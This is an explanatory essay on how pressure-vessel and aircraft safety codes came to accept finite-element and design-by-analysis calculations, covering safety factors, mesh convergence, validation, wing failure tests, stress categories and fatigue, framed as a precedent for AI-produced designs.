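# How safety codes came to accept computer analysis, and whether the precedent fits AI-produced designs

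## Safety codes, design margins and what a finite-element program calculates

A safety code is a set of technical rules for things whose failure can kill people, such as boilers, buildings, aircraft and nuclear reactors. A standards body or government agency writes the code, which gains legal force when a government adopts it. Engineers long showed compliance mainly by using formulas printed in the code or by testing the object itself. In the 1940s, the bodies that write the codes began to accept other calculations too. After the 1960s, many of these came from finite-element analysis, a computer method that divides a structure into small pieces and solves for how they deform together. Regulators now face a similar decision about designs that engineers make with AI, so the older decisions have some value as a precedent.

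When a safety body accepts a computed result, that result can replace formulas and detail rules, a physical test, or the engineer's judgment. Computation mostly displaced formulas in pressure vessels, hand arithmetic in buildings, and some tests in aircraft. Judgment, which the common account says was replaced, mostly moved into code tables, signatures and review.

A thickness formula for a vessel wall keeps the average stress in the wall below an allowed value. Higher local stresses exist, for instance where a domed end curves into the cylinder, but the designer does not calculate them. According to an ASME criteria document hosted by MIT OpenCourseWare, the safety factor and rules of detail, such as a minimum radius for that curve, allow for these stresses. The evidence for the formula is therefore the record of past vessels as well as its arithmetic. *Finite Element Analysis of Pressure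 Vessels* (Jones, 1989), a talk to boiler inspectors, gives the example of L. P. Zick's 1951 method for tanks resting on cradles. Finite-element studies later showed the method to be somewhat inexact, but the tanks that engineers had designed with it for about 40 years had run safely.

A test can expose a flaw that nobody thought to calculate, but only if the flaw shows up under the test conditions. Jones also described an autoclave (a pressurized oven) in Orange County, California, that had gone through a hydrotest, in which the maker fills a vessel with water and raises the pressure above the working level. The autoclave exploded in 1988 during its first working cycle, causing death and injury.

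### How a code becomes law

In 1905 a boiler explosion killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. Six years later the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) began work on its Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code. ASME says the first edition had 114 small pages. Volunteers still write the code, following the procedure described in ASME's *Standards & Certification FAQ*. Each committee must balance users, manufacturers, insurers, universities, regulators and others so that no group dominates. Consensus takes more than a simple majority but not unanimity. Members must consider every objection, and anyone may comment on a draft or appeal.

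The standard is binding only when a contract or regulation incorporates it. Indiana's boiler rules, in the Indiana Administrative Code's *Adoption by reference; approval of revisions*, adopt the 2019 edition "as if fully set out" there. Lower, Oland and Rose (2022) explain in *Equivalent Safety Evaluation of the 2021 Edition* that the federal pipeline regulator does the same with particular editions, which then have the full force of law. In the same report, written at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, they count 50 states that have adopted at least some of the Code.

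The requirements behind that count vary considerably. Section VIII of the Code covers pressure vessels. Its Division 1 relies mainly on design by formula, meaning equations and detail rules without a full stress calculation. Division 2 also allows design by analysis, in which the designer calculates stresses or a collapse load and compares them with code limits. According to the National Board's *Tabulation of ASME Boiler and Pressure Vessel Codes* (2024), New York, Massachusetts, Michigan and Mississippi require Division 1 by law but not Division 2, while Florida and Louisiana require neither. So a committee's decision to accept a new kind of calculation does not become law everywhere at once. Regulations can also lag behind the Code. In 2022 the pipeline rules still cited the 2007 edition, although ASME does not let manufacturers put its certification mark on a new vessel built to a superseded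 edition. An operator facing this conflict could apply for a waiver, which the regulator took 6 to 12 months or longer to review.

An Authorized Inspector makes the final check. Code text reproduced by the Wisconsin Legislature requires the inspector to work for a state, a city, a Canadian province or an insurance company and to pass a written examination. The manufacturer cannot apply the mark without the inspector's approval. Where the Code has no rule for a detail, the manufacturer proposes a design as safe as the rules would give, and the inspector accepts or refuses it.

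Building codes work similarly. A standards organization publishes a model code, such as the International Building Code, and local governments adopt and alter it, as Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Code or standard?* describes. For aircraft and reactors, federal agencies write the main rules themselves.

### Why codes divide by a design factor

Code writers keep the allowed stress well below the strength of the material by dividing that strength by a design factor. Lower and colleagues report that, for boilers and Division 1 vessels at ordinary temperatures, the allowed stress is the smaller of two-thirds of the yield strength (the stress at which the metal starts to stretch permanently) and the tensile strength (the stress at which it breaks) divided by 3.5. For a steel that yields at 250 megapascals (MPa, newtons per square millimetre) and breaks at 400 MPa, these values are 167 and 114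 MPa, so the allowed stress is 114 MPa.

Before July 1999 the divisor in Division 1 was 4, which would have allowed this steel only 100 MPa. The Welding Research Council's *Evaluation of Design Margins for Section VIII, Div. 1 and 2* (1998) presented the technical case for the change. ASME first introduced the change through two Code Cases, which are question-and-answer rulings that let manufacturers use a new rule before it enters the main text.

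The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, lists five things a safety factor compensates for: higher loads than expected, worse material than expected, imperfect theory of how the part fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Engineers can sometimes put probabilities on the first two, but not on the other three, which concern mistakes in the theory or in its use. Hansson points out that it is hard to see how a calculation could correct for the possibility that it is itself wrong. This matters when someone argues that better computation justifies a smaller factor, because better computation improves the theory of failure but does nothing about bad steel and gives engineers new ways to make mistakes.

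### What a finite-element program calculates

Take a steel bar one metre long whose cross-section tapers evenly from 200 to 100 square millimetres. A wall holds the thick end, and a force of 10 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of a small car, pulls on the thin end. The stiffness of the steel, $E$, is 200 gigapascals. This problem needs no computer. The stress at any point is the force divided by the area there, so it rises from 50 MPa at the wall to 100 MPa at the tip. Adding up the stretch of every thin slice gives a logarithmic formula, which also appears in Penn State course notes on the method:

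$$\delta = \frac{F L}{E\,(A_1 - A_2)} \ln\frac{A_1}{A_2} = 0.347 \text{ mm}$$

A finite-element program reaches its answer differently. With two elements (the small pieces), the steps are these:

1. Cut the bar into two halves, each 500 mm long. The unknowns are the movement of the midpoint, $u_1$, and of the tip, $u_2$.
2. Treat each half as a spring with stiffness $EA/L$, where $A$ is its average area and $L$ its length. The areas are 175 and 125 square millimetres, so the stiffnesses are 70,000 and 50,000 newtons per millimetre. The average area is the right one to use: Valencia Otálvaro, in *CSMD*, derives the stiffness of a tapered element and gets exactly this result, on the usual assumption that movement varies in a straight line along the element.
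3. Require the forces to balance at the midpoint and at the tip:

$$120{,}000\,u_1 - 50{,}000\,u_2 = 0$$
$$-50{,}000\,u_1 + 50{,}000\,u_2 = 10{,}000$$

4. Solve the equations. The midpoint moves 0.143 mm and the tip 0.343 mm.
5. Work back to stress. The thin half has stretched by 0.200 mm over 500 mm, a strain of 0.0004. Multiplying by the stiffness of steel gives 80 MPa.

An industrial model follows the same steps with far more unknowns. For the bar, more elements give better answers, but not equally fast for both quantities:

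| Elements | Stretch (mm) | Error | Peak stress (MPa) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 3.8% | 67 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.343 | 1.1% | 80 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.346 | 0.3% | 89 | 11% |
| 8 | 0.346 | 0.1% | 94 | 6% |
| Exact | 0.347 | | 100 | |

A coarse mesh (the pattern of elements) can give nearly the right movement but badly wrong stress. The stretch is a total over the whole bar, so errors in one place partly cancel errors in another. Stress depends on how sharply the movement changes along the bar at one spot, and each of these simple elements can hold only one value of stress.

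If the pull is raised to 15 kilonewtons, the true peak stress is 150 MPa, well over the code's limit of 114 MPa for the steel, but the one-element model gives 100 MPa and the bar passes. An engineer who measured the stretch of the real bar would find the model's prediction within 4% and might feel reassured.

Realistic parts behave the same way. *Mesh convergence*, a chapter in the manual for the commercial program Abaqus, works through a metal lug with a hole on four increasingly fine meshes. From the coarsest to the finest, the movement at the hole changes by under 3%, but the stress there rises from 256 to 345 MPa and the computing time increases sixteenfold. A fifth mesh, fine only around the hole, gives nearly the same stress as the finest one in about 15% of the computing time, but the analyst has to know where to refine.

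### Verification, validation and the domain of validity

Two separate checks apply to such a model. Verification checks that a program solves its equations correctly. Validation checks, against physical measurements, that the equations describe the real thing well enough for the purpose. NAFEMS's *What is Verification and Validation?*, a leaflet that the engineering-simulation association issued with ASME, classes verification as a matter of mathematics and validation as a matter of physics.

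Verification has two parts, and different people do them. Software developers compare the program with problems whose exact answers they know, as the table does for the bar. The analyst then has to estimate the error that comes from the mesh, usually by solving the same problem again on finer ones. Developers cannot do this on the analyst's behalf, since they never see the mesh. NAFEMS names missing mesh studies as often the largest omission in the verification of solid mechanics models. Its companion article, NAFEMS's *The Importance of Mesh Convergence Part 1*, recommends at least three runs, unless two different meshes already agree. (Later standards turned this comparison into a numerical measure of mesh error.)

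Validation needs an experiment, and NAFEMS advises keeping the measurements from the modelers until they have finished their prediction. People who know the answer tend to tune the model until it matches, and a match obtained that way is little evidence that the model can predict the next test. Validation also depends on what the model will be used for. A measured stretch would support using the one-element bar to predict stretch, but not peak stress.

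A method's domain of validity is the range of shapes, materials and loads for which it has been shown to agree with tests. Suppose the bar's steel yields at 250 MPa. The thin end reaches that stress at 25 kilonewtons, and beyond that load the metal there no longer stretches in proportion to the load. At 30 kilonewtons, a model that assumes proportional stretching will give a stretch that approaches 1.04 mm as the mesh is refined, three times the figure at 10 kilonewtons. The real bar would stretch further because the metal near its thin end has yielded, but verification would not detect the error.

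### What the program leaves to its user

Before the program calculates anything, somebody has to choose the geometry, supports, loads, element type, mesh and material behavior. Small simplifications of the geometry can greatly change the result. The Abaqus lug meets its parent structure at a perfectly sharp corner, where the theoretical stress is infinite, and the calculated stress there rises from 312 to 496 MPa over the four meshes without converging. A real lug would have a small rounded fillet, so the analyst must either model the fillet or disregard the stress calculated there.

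Supports are no easier to model. The calculation assumes that the wall holding the bar is perfectly rigid, but NAFEMS notes that no laboratory has a truly clamped end. NAFEMS has also met organizations that accept a mesh's element size as "historical legacy" without knowing how it affects accuracy.

Jones describes a project from the late 1960s that involved many of these choices. A coolant pump for a naval reactor had bent at its flange during testing, and a team of four or five spent about six months finding out why. They used a two-dimensional model, so they had to leave out the pump's exit nozzle. They represented the separate flange bolts as a continuous ring, then cut the ring's stiffness around the circumference almost to zero so that it would not act as a hoop. The temperatures came from a different program, and the team wrote another to transfer them. Jones thought in 1989 that one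 experienced person could do the job in a month, though that person would still have had to decide how to represent the bolts.

Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare warn that input errors can produce "wildly incorrect results that may be overlooked by the analyst", and advise doing hand calculations and experiments alongside the program. According to Lower and colleagues, the ASME Code neither requires nor prohibits computers, and designers who use them are responsible for every technical assumption in the program, including those its developers made. On many projects, a licensed engineer's seal identifies who bears that responsibility.

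## Aircraft strength from the 1940s: analysis allowed where experience has shown it reliable

US aircraft rules set a condition for accepting calculations well before engineers had finite-element programs. *Proof of structure*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows a manufacturer to use structural analysis only for a structure like those "for which experience has shown this method to be reliable". It requires tests for any other structure and does not mention computers.

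The sentence is in section 25.307 of the rules for transport airplanes, which include airliners. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) moved it there in 1964 from section 4b.202 of the older Civil Aeronautics Manual. According to the FAA's *Proof of Structure* (2014), an advisory circular on how to comply, the wording changed in the move but the intent has stayed the same since the early 1940s. The rules for large helicopters contain the same condition, which was still in force in July 2026 according to *Proof of structure* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

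Aviation therefore needed no new rule to accept finite-element analysis, but manufacturers had to test a given kind of structure until the method had a record of reliability for it. For tanks designed with Zick's method, the record was 40 years of safe service. For aircraft, it comes mostly from tests, although the FAA also considers service experience.

### Limit load, ultimate load and the rule's last sentence

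Aircraft rules define strength with two loads. Limit load is the highest load that designers expect in service, and the structure must carry it without harmful permanent deformation. Ultimate load is limit load times a factor of safety, usually 1.5, and the structure must carry it for at least three seconds without failing. Engineers usually report test results as percentages of limit load, so a wing has to reach 150%. A wing that breaks at 140% fails the rule, even though it could carry every load its designers expect.

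Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), a manufacturer that shows ultimate strength by analysis must also show that deformation has no significant effect, that the analysis fully accounts for it, or that the method's assumptions are enough to cover it. A large wing can bend upward by several meters before it breaks, so the loads act on a different shape from the one in the drawings. A program that balances forces on the undeformed shape leaves out this effect, much as the proportional model of the steel bar left out yielding.

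The last sentence of section 25.307(a) determines how far a test has to go. From 1980, when the FAA added it, until December 2014, it allowed the agency's Administrator to require ultimate-load tests where limit-load tests might be inadequate. Its replacement requires manufacturers to test further where experience does not support the analysis, to levels "sufficient to verify structural behavior" up to the limit and ultimate loads. The rule does not give a number for those levels.

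The FAA made the change to match the European rule. In its proposal, *Harmonization of Airworthiness Standards* (2013), it predicted that the package of changes would cut certification costs without harming safety. One commenter thought the new sentence was dangerously loose because "up to" ultimate load could mean any lower load, so a manufacturer might test to 10% of limit load and claim compliance. The FAA replied in the Federal Register (2014) that the phrase describes the loads for which the manufacturer must verify the structure, not the load in the test. Normally the test has to go to ultimate load, but the agency may accept less when relevant earlier tests support the analysis.

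Another commenter wanted to replace "reliable" with "dependable and conservative". The FAA kept "reliable", which had been in the rule since 1965, and called it clear. The change would have mattered, because a method can be accurate on average and still overestimate strength in half the cases, which is a serious problem if the designer has left no margin.

The same commenter asked the FAA to explain the absolute need to validate models. The FAA answered that validation concerns how a manufacturer shows compliance, not the airworthiness standard itself, and that the circular covers it. The agency's most direct statement about finite-element models is therefore in a document that is, by its own terms, "neither mandatory nor regulatory". Manufacturers still have to convince the FAA that their analysis is reliable, so they cannot ignore the circular. The FAA reserves the right to ask for more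 from a manufacturer that has followed it.

### The 2014 circular

The circular accepts standard engineering methods and formulas as reliable when the paths that loads take through a structure are well defined and the engineer understands the limits of the method. For complex structures in modern aircraft, it accepts formulas and finite-element models as reliable only when full-scale tests, on the ground or in flight, have validated them. The FAA therefore distinguishes between simple and complex structures, and doesn't trust a hand calculation more than a computed one. In a full-scale test, the specimen has the dimensions of the real part but doesn't have to be a whole airplane.

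Manufacturers build up to that scale in steps. They begin with coupons, small samples of material that a laboratory pulls or crushes to measure strength. Details come next, such as a joint, a splice or the end of a stringer (a long stiffener attached to the skin). Sub-components are larger three-dimensional pieces, such as a wing panel or a section of a spar (the main beam of a wing). A component is a complete wing, fin or fuselage section, and the largest specimen is a nearly complete airframe.

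Tests of coupons and details show how much strength varies, because a laboratory can break many of them. They cannot show how a whole wing shares its load among hundreds of parts, which is the main thing a finite-element model of the wing predicts. Engineers check that prediction by loading the large specimen to limit load under several conditions and comparing the measurements with the model. An ultimate-load test often bends the specimen permanently, so they can seldom repeat it under other conditions. The circular therefore lets them combine several load cases in one test, so that each section of the structure carries its own worst-case load.

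How much of this a manufacturer has to do depends mainly on which of three classes the structure belongs to:

| Class | Structure | Usual way to show strength |
|---|---|---|
| New | Significantly different concepts or materials from tested designs, or behavior that earlier tests and analysis do not predict adequately | Analysis plus new tests to limit and ultimate load |
| Similar new | Concepts and materials comparable to those of a tested design | Analysis validated by earlier tests, plus limited new tests |
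| Derivative/similar | Concepts, stress levels and materials nearly identical to those on which engineers validated the method | Analysis supported by earlier tests |

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a heavier version of an airplane that has already passed its tests. If the manufacturer thickens some parts and enlarges some fasteners but keeps the materials and overall layout, the original tests may be enough. If it changes the spacing of the wing's ribs, the finite-element model may need extensive changes, and the manufacturer may have to test again.

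The manufacturer proposes the class and has to justify it by comparing the new structure with the tested one in external loads, internal stresses, materials, layout and deflection, and by reporting how far it is extrapolating beyond the stresses in the test. The amount of testing also depends on what a failure would do to the airplane as a whole and whether heavy interior items could break loose and hurt people. The circular does not quantify terms such as "nearly identical" and "relatively minor", so engineers at the manufacturer and the FAA have to agree on what they mean for each design.

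The fourth route to approval is testing alone. Some structures have no reliable method of analysis, and some manufacturers prefer to test anyway. The circular calls this impractical in most cases, because the rule covers every critical loading condition. A single test can also mislead, because the specimen may be stronger than the production parts. If the structure has only one path for a flight load, the manufacturer must therefore raise the test load. For metal the usual increase is 15%, which raises the ultimate-load test from 150% to 172.5% of limit load.

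Metal poured into a mold varies more than rolled or forged metal, so critical castings had to carry an extra factor of at least 1.25. Under the same 2014 FAA rule, a manufacturer can now reduce that factor to 1.0 by showing that the casting's properties vary no more than those of comparable rolled or forged metal. It must also inspect the whole surface of every casting, test coupons cut from production castings, and load one casting to limit and ultimate load. A commenter wanted the FAA to drop this option, but the agency held that the extra controls kept safety at the same level. As Hansson's list would suggest, the smaller factor depends on control over the metal, not on a better stress calculation.

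### Wings that broke before 150%

A wing test of the C-17, a military transport that McDonnell Douglas built for the US Air Force, exposed a serious failure of prediction. On October 1, 1992, engineers loaded a test airframe to simulate a 585,000-pound aircraft meeting a strong gust at 32,100 feet. Both wings broke at about 128% of limit load, with the upper skin buckling between the engines. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, described the investigation in testimony the following March. *Status of the C-17 Development Program* (Conahan 1993) gave three causes: a computational error, an optimistic method of predicting how the structure would respond to load, and a high and uneven distribution of the pads used in the test.

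The analysis was wrong and the test was imperfect, and early suspicion had fallen on both. The Los Angeles Times' *Air Force Sends Experts to Look at C-17 Wings* cited sources who said that a manufacturing defect would not have buckled both wings at the same point, which left a design error or a mistake in the test. When engineers checked the rest of the wing for the same two mistakes in the analysis, they found other areas that needed changes, and they later found parts of the fuselage that needed strengthening. Tests of small parts alone might well have missed these problems, because the mistakes concerned how the larger structure responds.

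The Air Force limited its test aircraft to 80% of limit load until a strengthened wing could pass. McDonnell Douglas added about 840 pounds of metal and tried again in September 1993, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Air Force, McDonnell Say C-17 Test 'Unclear'*. The left wing broke at 144% of limit load. The damage began in the outer wing, where the upper cap of a spar did not meet its specification. The Air Force at first called the result "unclear" because the damaged part, near the tip, appeared to have reached its own 150% load. The manufacturer and a review team appointed by the Secretary of the Air Force then concluded that the wing had passed. They based this on an engineering analysis, according to Conahan (1994), *The C-17 Program Update and Proposed Settlement*.

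There was a reasonable case for accepting the wing, since the failure started in an identifiable substandard part and a second full test would have taken time and money. The FAA's circular later took a similar approach to civil aircraft, making the need for more tests after an early failure depend on how well engineers understand the cause and whether the test can validate the analysis. But the C-17 test was meant to check a method that had already proved optimistic, and the review used analysis to excuse a shortfall in that test. The judges were also fairly close to the program. The 150% figure was a contract requirement, and the Air Force was the customer. Conahan had told Congress six months earlier that the Air Force was such a strong advocate for the C-17 that it seemed unwilling or unable to evaluate it objectively.

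Some defense officials also disliked the repair, which attached stainless steel straps to aluminum stringers and could lead to corrosion. McDonnell Douglas eventually agreed to redesign the wing at its own expense and to use the new design from the 29th production aircraft at the latest. About a quarter of the planned fleet of 120 would keep the straps.

Early breaks like this one were unusual by then, which the Los Angeles Times credited to computerized design. In the Boeing 777's January 1995 test, for example, the wings passed 150%, bent about 25 feet, and broke at the load engineers had forecast, Aviation Week reported.

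Airbus came close to the same result with the A380 in February 2006, but the wing broke before reaching the target. According to FlightGlobal's *Airbus A380 test wing breaks just below ultimate load target*, it broke between the inboard and outboard engines at 145–150% of limit load, after bending 7.4 meters. Airbus's head of engineering, Alain Garcia, said that a result within 3% of the target showed how accurate the finite-element model was. That is a fair comment on the model, which did far better than the C-17 analysis. But Garcia also said that Airbus had left "no margin at ultimate load" to save weight, so even a 3% error in the unsafe direction meant that the wing failed the test. A rule requiring "conservative" methods would have addressed this problem.

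The test specimen had the first set of wings Airbus built, and Airbus had already refined the design for production. It planned to adjust the model to match the break, then use it to show that the production wings were strong enough. NAFEMS's warning about tuning a model until it matches applies here, although the risk is smaller when the next structure is nearly the same as the one that broke. The circular's derivative class is based on the same reasoning. Garcia expected to extrapolate from the test results for aircraft developed over the next 40 to 50 years.

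The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) said at the time only that certification was still under way and that Airbus had not yet officially briefed it on the cause. In March, Noël Forgeard, co-chief executive of Airbus's majority owner EADS, told reporters that Airbus would not repeat the test. Flight International reported that he allowed for "minor local reinforcement somewhere". EASA certified the A380 that December.

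In a 2009 static test of the Boeing 787, whose wings and fuselage are mostly carbon-fiber composite, layers of the composite separated where the wings join the fuselage, at loads well below 150% of the highest load expected in service. Aerospace Testing International attributes the separation to stress concentrations and describes a repair that added fittings at 34 stringer locations. Boeing blamed manufacturing, while insiders pointed to a design flaw. If the insiders were right, the analysis had missed a local stress in a material with a short record in airliner wings, but if the fault was in manufacturing, an analysis of the intended design could not have found it.

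## Pressure vessels, 1914 to 1968: from thickness formulas to design by analysis

In the 1960s, ASME allowed a pressure vessel to have a thinner wall if its designer calculated the stresses that ASME listed and kept each kind within its limit. The aviation authorities instead accepted calculation on the basis of a method's record.

### A one-line formula and a large factor

Boiler explosions led to the first rules. C F Braun & Co's *A Review of Piping and Pressure Vessel Code Design Criteria* (1969), a study by an engineering firm for the US Atomic Energy Commission, gives the official count for 1895 to 1904 as 3,612 explosions, about one a day, with more than 7,600 deaths. Massachusetts created a Board of Boiler Rules in 1907. Other states followed, but their rules differed, so a boiler legal in one state could be illegal in the next, and it was risky for manufacturers to build boilers before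 they had orders. ASME's committee worked largely from the Massachusetts rules and published its own in *Report of the committee to formulate standard specifications* (1914). Section VIII, for pressure vessels that have no fire under them, followed in 1925.

The central calculation takes one line. Pressure pushes the two halves of a cylinder apart, and the wall on each side holds them together. If the cylinder has inside radius $R$ and wall thickness $t$, a pressure $P$ puts a force of $2PR$ on each millimetre of its length, and metal of total thickness $2t$ resists it. The average stress in the wall is therefore

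$$\sigma = \frac{PR}{t}$$

Engineers call this the hoop stress, because it acts around the cylinder like the tension in a barrel hoop. Iowa still limits this stress in old power boilers. For boilers installed before July 1983, the rules of the Iowa Legislature (2025) give the highest working pressure as

$$P = \frac{TS \cdot t \cdot E}{R \cdot FS}$$

Here $TS$ is the tensile strength of the plate, $E$ is the efficiency of the lengthwise joint (a seam can be weaker than the plate it joins), and $FS$ is the factor of safety.

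The formula leaves out a good deal. C F Braun & Co describes a vessel 1.2 metres across with domed ends, designed for 0.92 MPa. The hoop stress in its cylinder was 138 MPa. In the knuckle, the tight curve at the edge of the dome, the highest stress was a pull of 162 MPa along the curve, but the same metal was also compressed around the circumference. Yielding in steel depends roughly on the difference between the largest and smallest stresses at a point, measured in three perpendicular directions. Here that difference, called the stress intensity, was 230 MPa, 67% above the hoop stress.

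A designer who followed the formula never saw the 230 MPa figure and relied on the detail rules and the design factor to cover it. Experience also shaped the allowed stresses, because the committee preferred values from successful service to values from tests.

The factor had other purposes too. The foreword to ASME's *Rules for Construction of Unfired Pressure Vessels* (1944) lists "a margin for deterioration in service" as one of the committee's aims, which is unrelated to how accurately anyone can calculate a stress.

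ASME had also agreed to a smaller safety factor before anyone had a computer. Oil refineries wanted large welded vessels, and in 1934 ASME and the American Petroleum Institute issued a joint code for them. It used a factor of 4 where Section VIII used 5, but many of its rules for details were stricter. Manufacturers and users disliked having two codes. A committee took fourteen years and five drafts to produce a single text, which ASME's Council approved in 1949, and the joint code lapsed at the end of 1956. By then engineers had accepted that a vessel could have a smaller safety factor if its design met stricter requirements in other respects.

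### The Special Committee, 1955 to 1968

In 1955 ASME set up the Special Committee to Review Code Stress Basis. Its task was to find out whether the Code could allow higher stresses without reducing safety. ASME told it to study foreign practice, to work "without being bound by precedent", and to make recommendations that were "logical rather than arbitrary or expeditious".

Some members wanted to keep the existing kind of design rules and improve them, while others wanted to rely on modern stress analysis. According to C F Braun & Co, the supporters of analysis won after much debate because the other side produced no real improvement in method.

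In 1958 the committee turned to rules for nuclear reactor vessels, which go through many cycles of heating and pressure and which inspectors often cannot reach once they are in service. ASME published these rules in 1963 as Section III. The committee then went back to ordinary pressure vessels and adapted the nuclear rules for them. ASME's main committee accepted the part on steels in November 1967 and the part on other metals in January 1968. The adapted rules became Section VIII, Division 2, and the older rules for ordinary vessels became Division 1.

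ASME (1969) explained in the criteria document for both sets of rules that detailed analysis would let designers replace "a larger factor which really reflected lack of knowledge" with a margin chosen for each kind of stress. In the same document, ASME coined the usual name for the procedure, design by analysis.

### Higher stress in return for analysis

Under the 1968 edition of Division 1, the allowed stress for ordinary steels was one-quarter of the tensile strength or five-eighths of the yield strength, whichever was smaller. Section III and Division 2 raised these fractions to one-third and two-thirds. The new allowed stress is written $S_m$.

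Take a vessel with an inside radius of 1,000 mm and a pressure of 10 MPa, made of a steel that breaks at 520 MPa and yields at 340 MPa. The required thickness is pressure times radius divided by allowed stress:

| | Design by formula (Division 1) | Design by analysis (Section III, Division 2) |
|---|---|---|
| From tensile strength | 520 / 4 = 130 MPa | 520 / 3 = 173 MPa |
| From yield strength | 340 × 5/8 = 213 MPa | 340 × 2/3 = 227 MPa |
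| Allowed stress (the smaller) | 130 MPa | 173 MPa |
| Wall thickness | 77 mm | 58 mm |

(The Code's full formula includes a correction for thick walls that would add about 4 mm to the first figure.) The thinner wall saves about a tonne of steel per metre of the vessel's length and leaves less metal to weld.

The saving depends on the steel. Tensile strength sets the allowed stress in both columns here, so the allowed stress rises by a third. For a soft steel that yields below 40% of its tensile strength, yield strength sets both allowed stresses, and the wall becomes only about 6% thinner.

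The Special Committee believed the increase was "quite safe" because detailed analysis removed the need for a large factor to cover unanalyzed areas. The argument is strong for knuckles and nozzles (the openings where pipes join a vessel), since the old method calculated little or nothing there. It is weaker for the plain cylinder, where designers already knew the hoop stress and detailed analysis gives almost the same value. The cylinder's nominal margin against bursting still falls from 4 to 3, which makes sense only if most of the old factor was meant to cover details such as knuckles and nozzles. ASME later lowered the Division 1 factor from 4 to 3.5 without requiring detailed analysis, which suggests that the plain cylinder did have more margin than it needed.

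The nuclear rules dealt separately with bad steel and poor welds, which stress analysis cannot correct. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Structural Design Notes* compare the safety factor of 3 in Section III with the factor of 5 in ASME's rules for heating boilers. The notes attribute the smaller factor for reactor vessels to the nuclear rules' requirements for far more material testing, control of fabrication and inspection in service. Stress analysis was therefore only part of what designers and manufacturers had to do to use a thinner wall.

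### Primary, secondary and peak stress

Once designers could calculate local stresses, ASME had to decide how to limit them. Many successful vessels would have exceeded the old limit at their knuckles, but a single higher limit would have been dangerous for the main wall. ASME therefore classified stresses by what happens when the metal yields.

A primary stress is one needed to balance the load. The hoop stress is an example. If it exceeds the yield strength through the whole wall, the pressure keeps stretching the wall, and only the hardening of the metal can stop it. Engineers say such a stress is not self-limiting.

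A secondary stress arises because neighboring parts have to fit together. Under pressure, a cylinder and its domed end would expand by different amounts if they were separate. Because they are joined, the metal near the joint bends. A small amount of yielding lets the parts fit, and the stress stops rising. Many stresses from uneven heating behave the same way.

Peak stress is the extra stress at a notch or small fillet. It causes no noticeable distortion, but it can start a crack if the load repeats often enough.

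The same number can therefore be acceptable or unacceptable. In the steel of the example, a hoop stress of 200 MPa from pressure is too high, while a secondary stress of 200 MPa from heating will usually pass. The limits are as follows, where membrane stress means the average through the thickness of the wall:

| Stress | Where it occurs | Limit | Limit for the example steel |
|---|---|---|---|
| General primary membrane | Plain cylinder wall | $S_m$ | 173 MPa |
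| Local primary membrane | Wall beside a nozzle | $1.5\,S_m$ | 260 MPa |
| Primary membrane plus bending | Center of a flat end | $1.5\,S_m$ | 260 MPa |
| Primary plus secondary | Joint between cylinder and end | $3\,S_m$ | 520 MPa |
| All of these plus peak | Notch or fillet | Fatigue curve | Depends on number of cycles |

The higher limit for bending comes from limit-load theory, which calculates the load at which a structure made of an ideal metal would collapse. The ideal metal stretches elastically up to its yield strength $S_y$ and then stretches without taking any more stress. Suppose a flat bar of this metal, with width $b$ and depth $h$, bends under a load. Its outer surfaces yield first, when the bending moment reaches

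$$M_y = \frac{bh^2}{6}S_y$$

The metal inside is still elastic and can carry more. The bar collapses only when the whole depth has yielded, at

$$M_L = \frac{bh^2}{4}S_y = 1.5\,M_y$$

An elastic calculation, which ignores yielding, would give a stress of 1.5 times the yield strength at collapse. Since $1.5\,S_m$ never exceeds the yield strength for ordinary steels, the rule leaves a safety factor of at least 1.5 against collapse in pure bending, the same as in tension.

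The margin is less even when pull and bending are combined. In theory, a rectangular bar at the permitted limit would collapse at about 1.3 to 1.7 times the load, depending on the mixture. ASME acknowledged that the factor varied, but considered a rule to make it uniform "needlessly complicated". Real steel hardens as it stretches, so it collapses at a higher load than the ideal metal assumed in the theory.

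### Why repeated loading sets the limit at 3 Sm

The limit of 520 MPa for secondary stress in the example is well above the yield strength of 340 MPa. The number comes from an elastic calculation, and it measures strain rather than a stress that exists in the metal.

Suppose that heating a vessel stretches the metal at one point by 0.25%, and cooling returns it to its original length. With a stiffness of 200 gigapascals, an elastic calculation gives a stress of 500 MPa. The metal behaves like this:

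1. On the first heating the stress rises to 340 MPa. The metal then yields, and the stress stays at 340 MPa until the stretch is complete.
2. Cooling takes away the full 500 MPa. The stress falls from 340 MPa through zero to 160 MPa of compression.
3. The second heating starts from that compression, so the stress rises by 500 MPa and just reaches 340 MPa. The metal does not yield again, and later cycles repeat this one.

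Engineers call this shakedown. The vessel yields once and then behaves elastically, because the first cycle has left a helpful compression behind.

If the heating stretches the metal by 0.4%, the calculated elastic stress is 800 MPa. Cooling would then need 460 MPa of compression, more than the metal can hold, so it yields in compression. It yields in tension on the next heating, repeats this on every cycle, and can crack after relatively few cycles. If a steady pressure acts at the same time, the vessel can also distort slightly more with each cycle until it fails, which engineers call incremental collapse or ratcheting.

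The boundary between the two cases is twice the yield strength, or 680 MPa here. For ordinary steels, $S_m$ is at most two-thirds of the yield strength, so $3\,S_m$ never exceeds that boundary. The committee allowed a higher $S_m$ for some hot stainless steels, which harden strongly when they stretch. The limit also supports the rest of the calculation, which assumes that the metal is elastic. Once a vessel has shaken down, that assumption is nearly true except in small areas around notches.

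### Fatigue tests on specimens and on vessels

Division 1 had no specific rules for fatigue, the cracking of metal under repeated load. Designers of engines and aircraft had studied fatigue for years, but in parts that went through millions of cycles. A pressure vessel may go through only a few thousand, at much higher strains, so the committee needed different data.

The committee used tests in which a machine repeatedly stretched a small polished specimen by a fixed amount, instead of applying a fixed force. These conditions match those at a notch in a vessel, where the metal yields but the elastic metal around it controls how far it can move. The committee then multiplied each strain by the stiffness of the metal to get an artificial stress that designers could compare directly with their elastic calculations.

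To get a design curve, the committee drew a line of best fit through the test results and reduced it by a factor of 2 on stress or 20 on the number of cycles, whichever gave the lower value. The factor of 20 had to cover scatter in the data and the effects of size and environment, and ASME warned that a vessel should not be expected to last twenty times its specified life.

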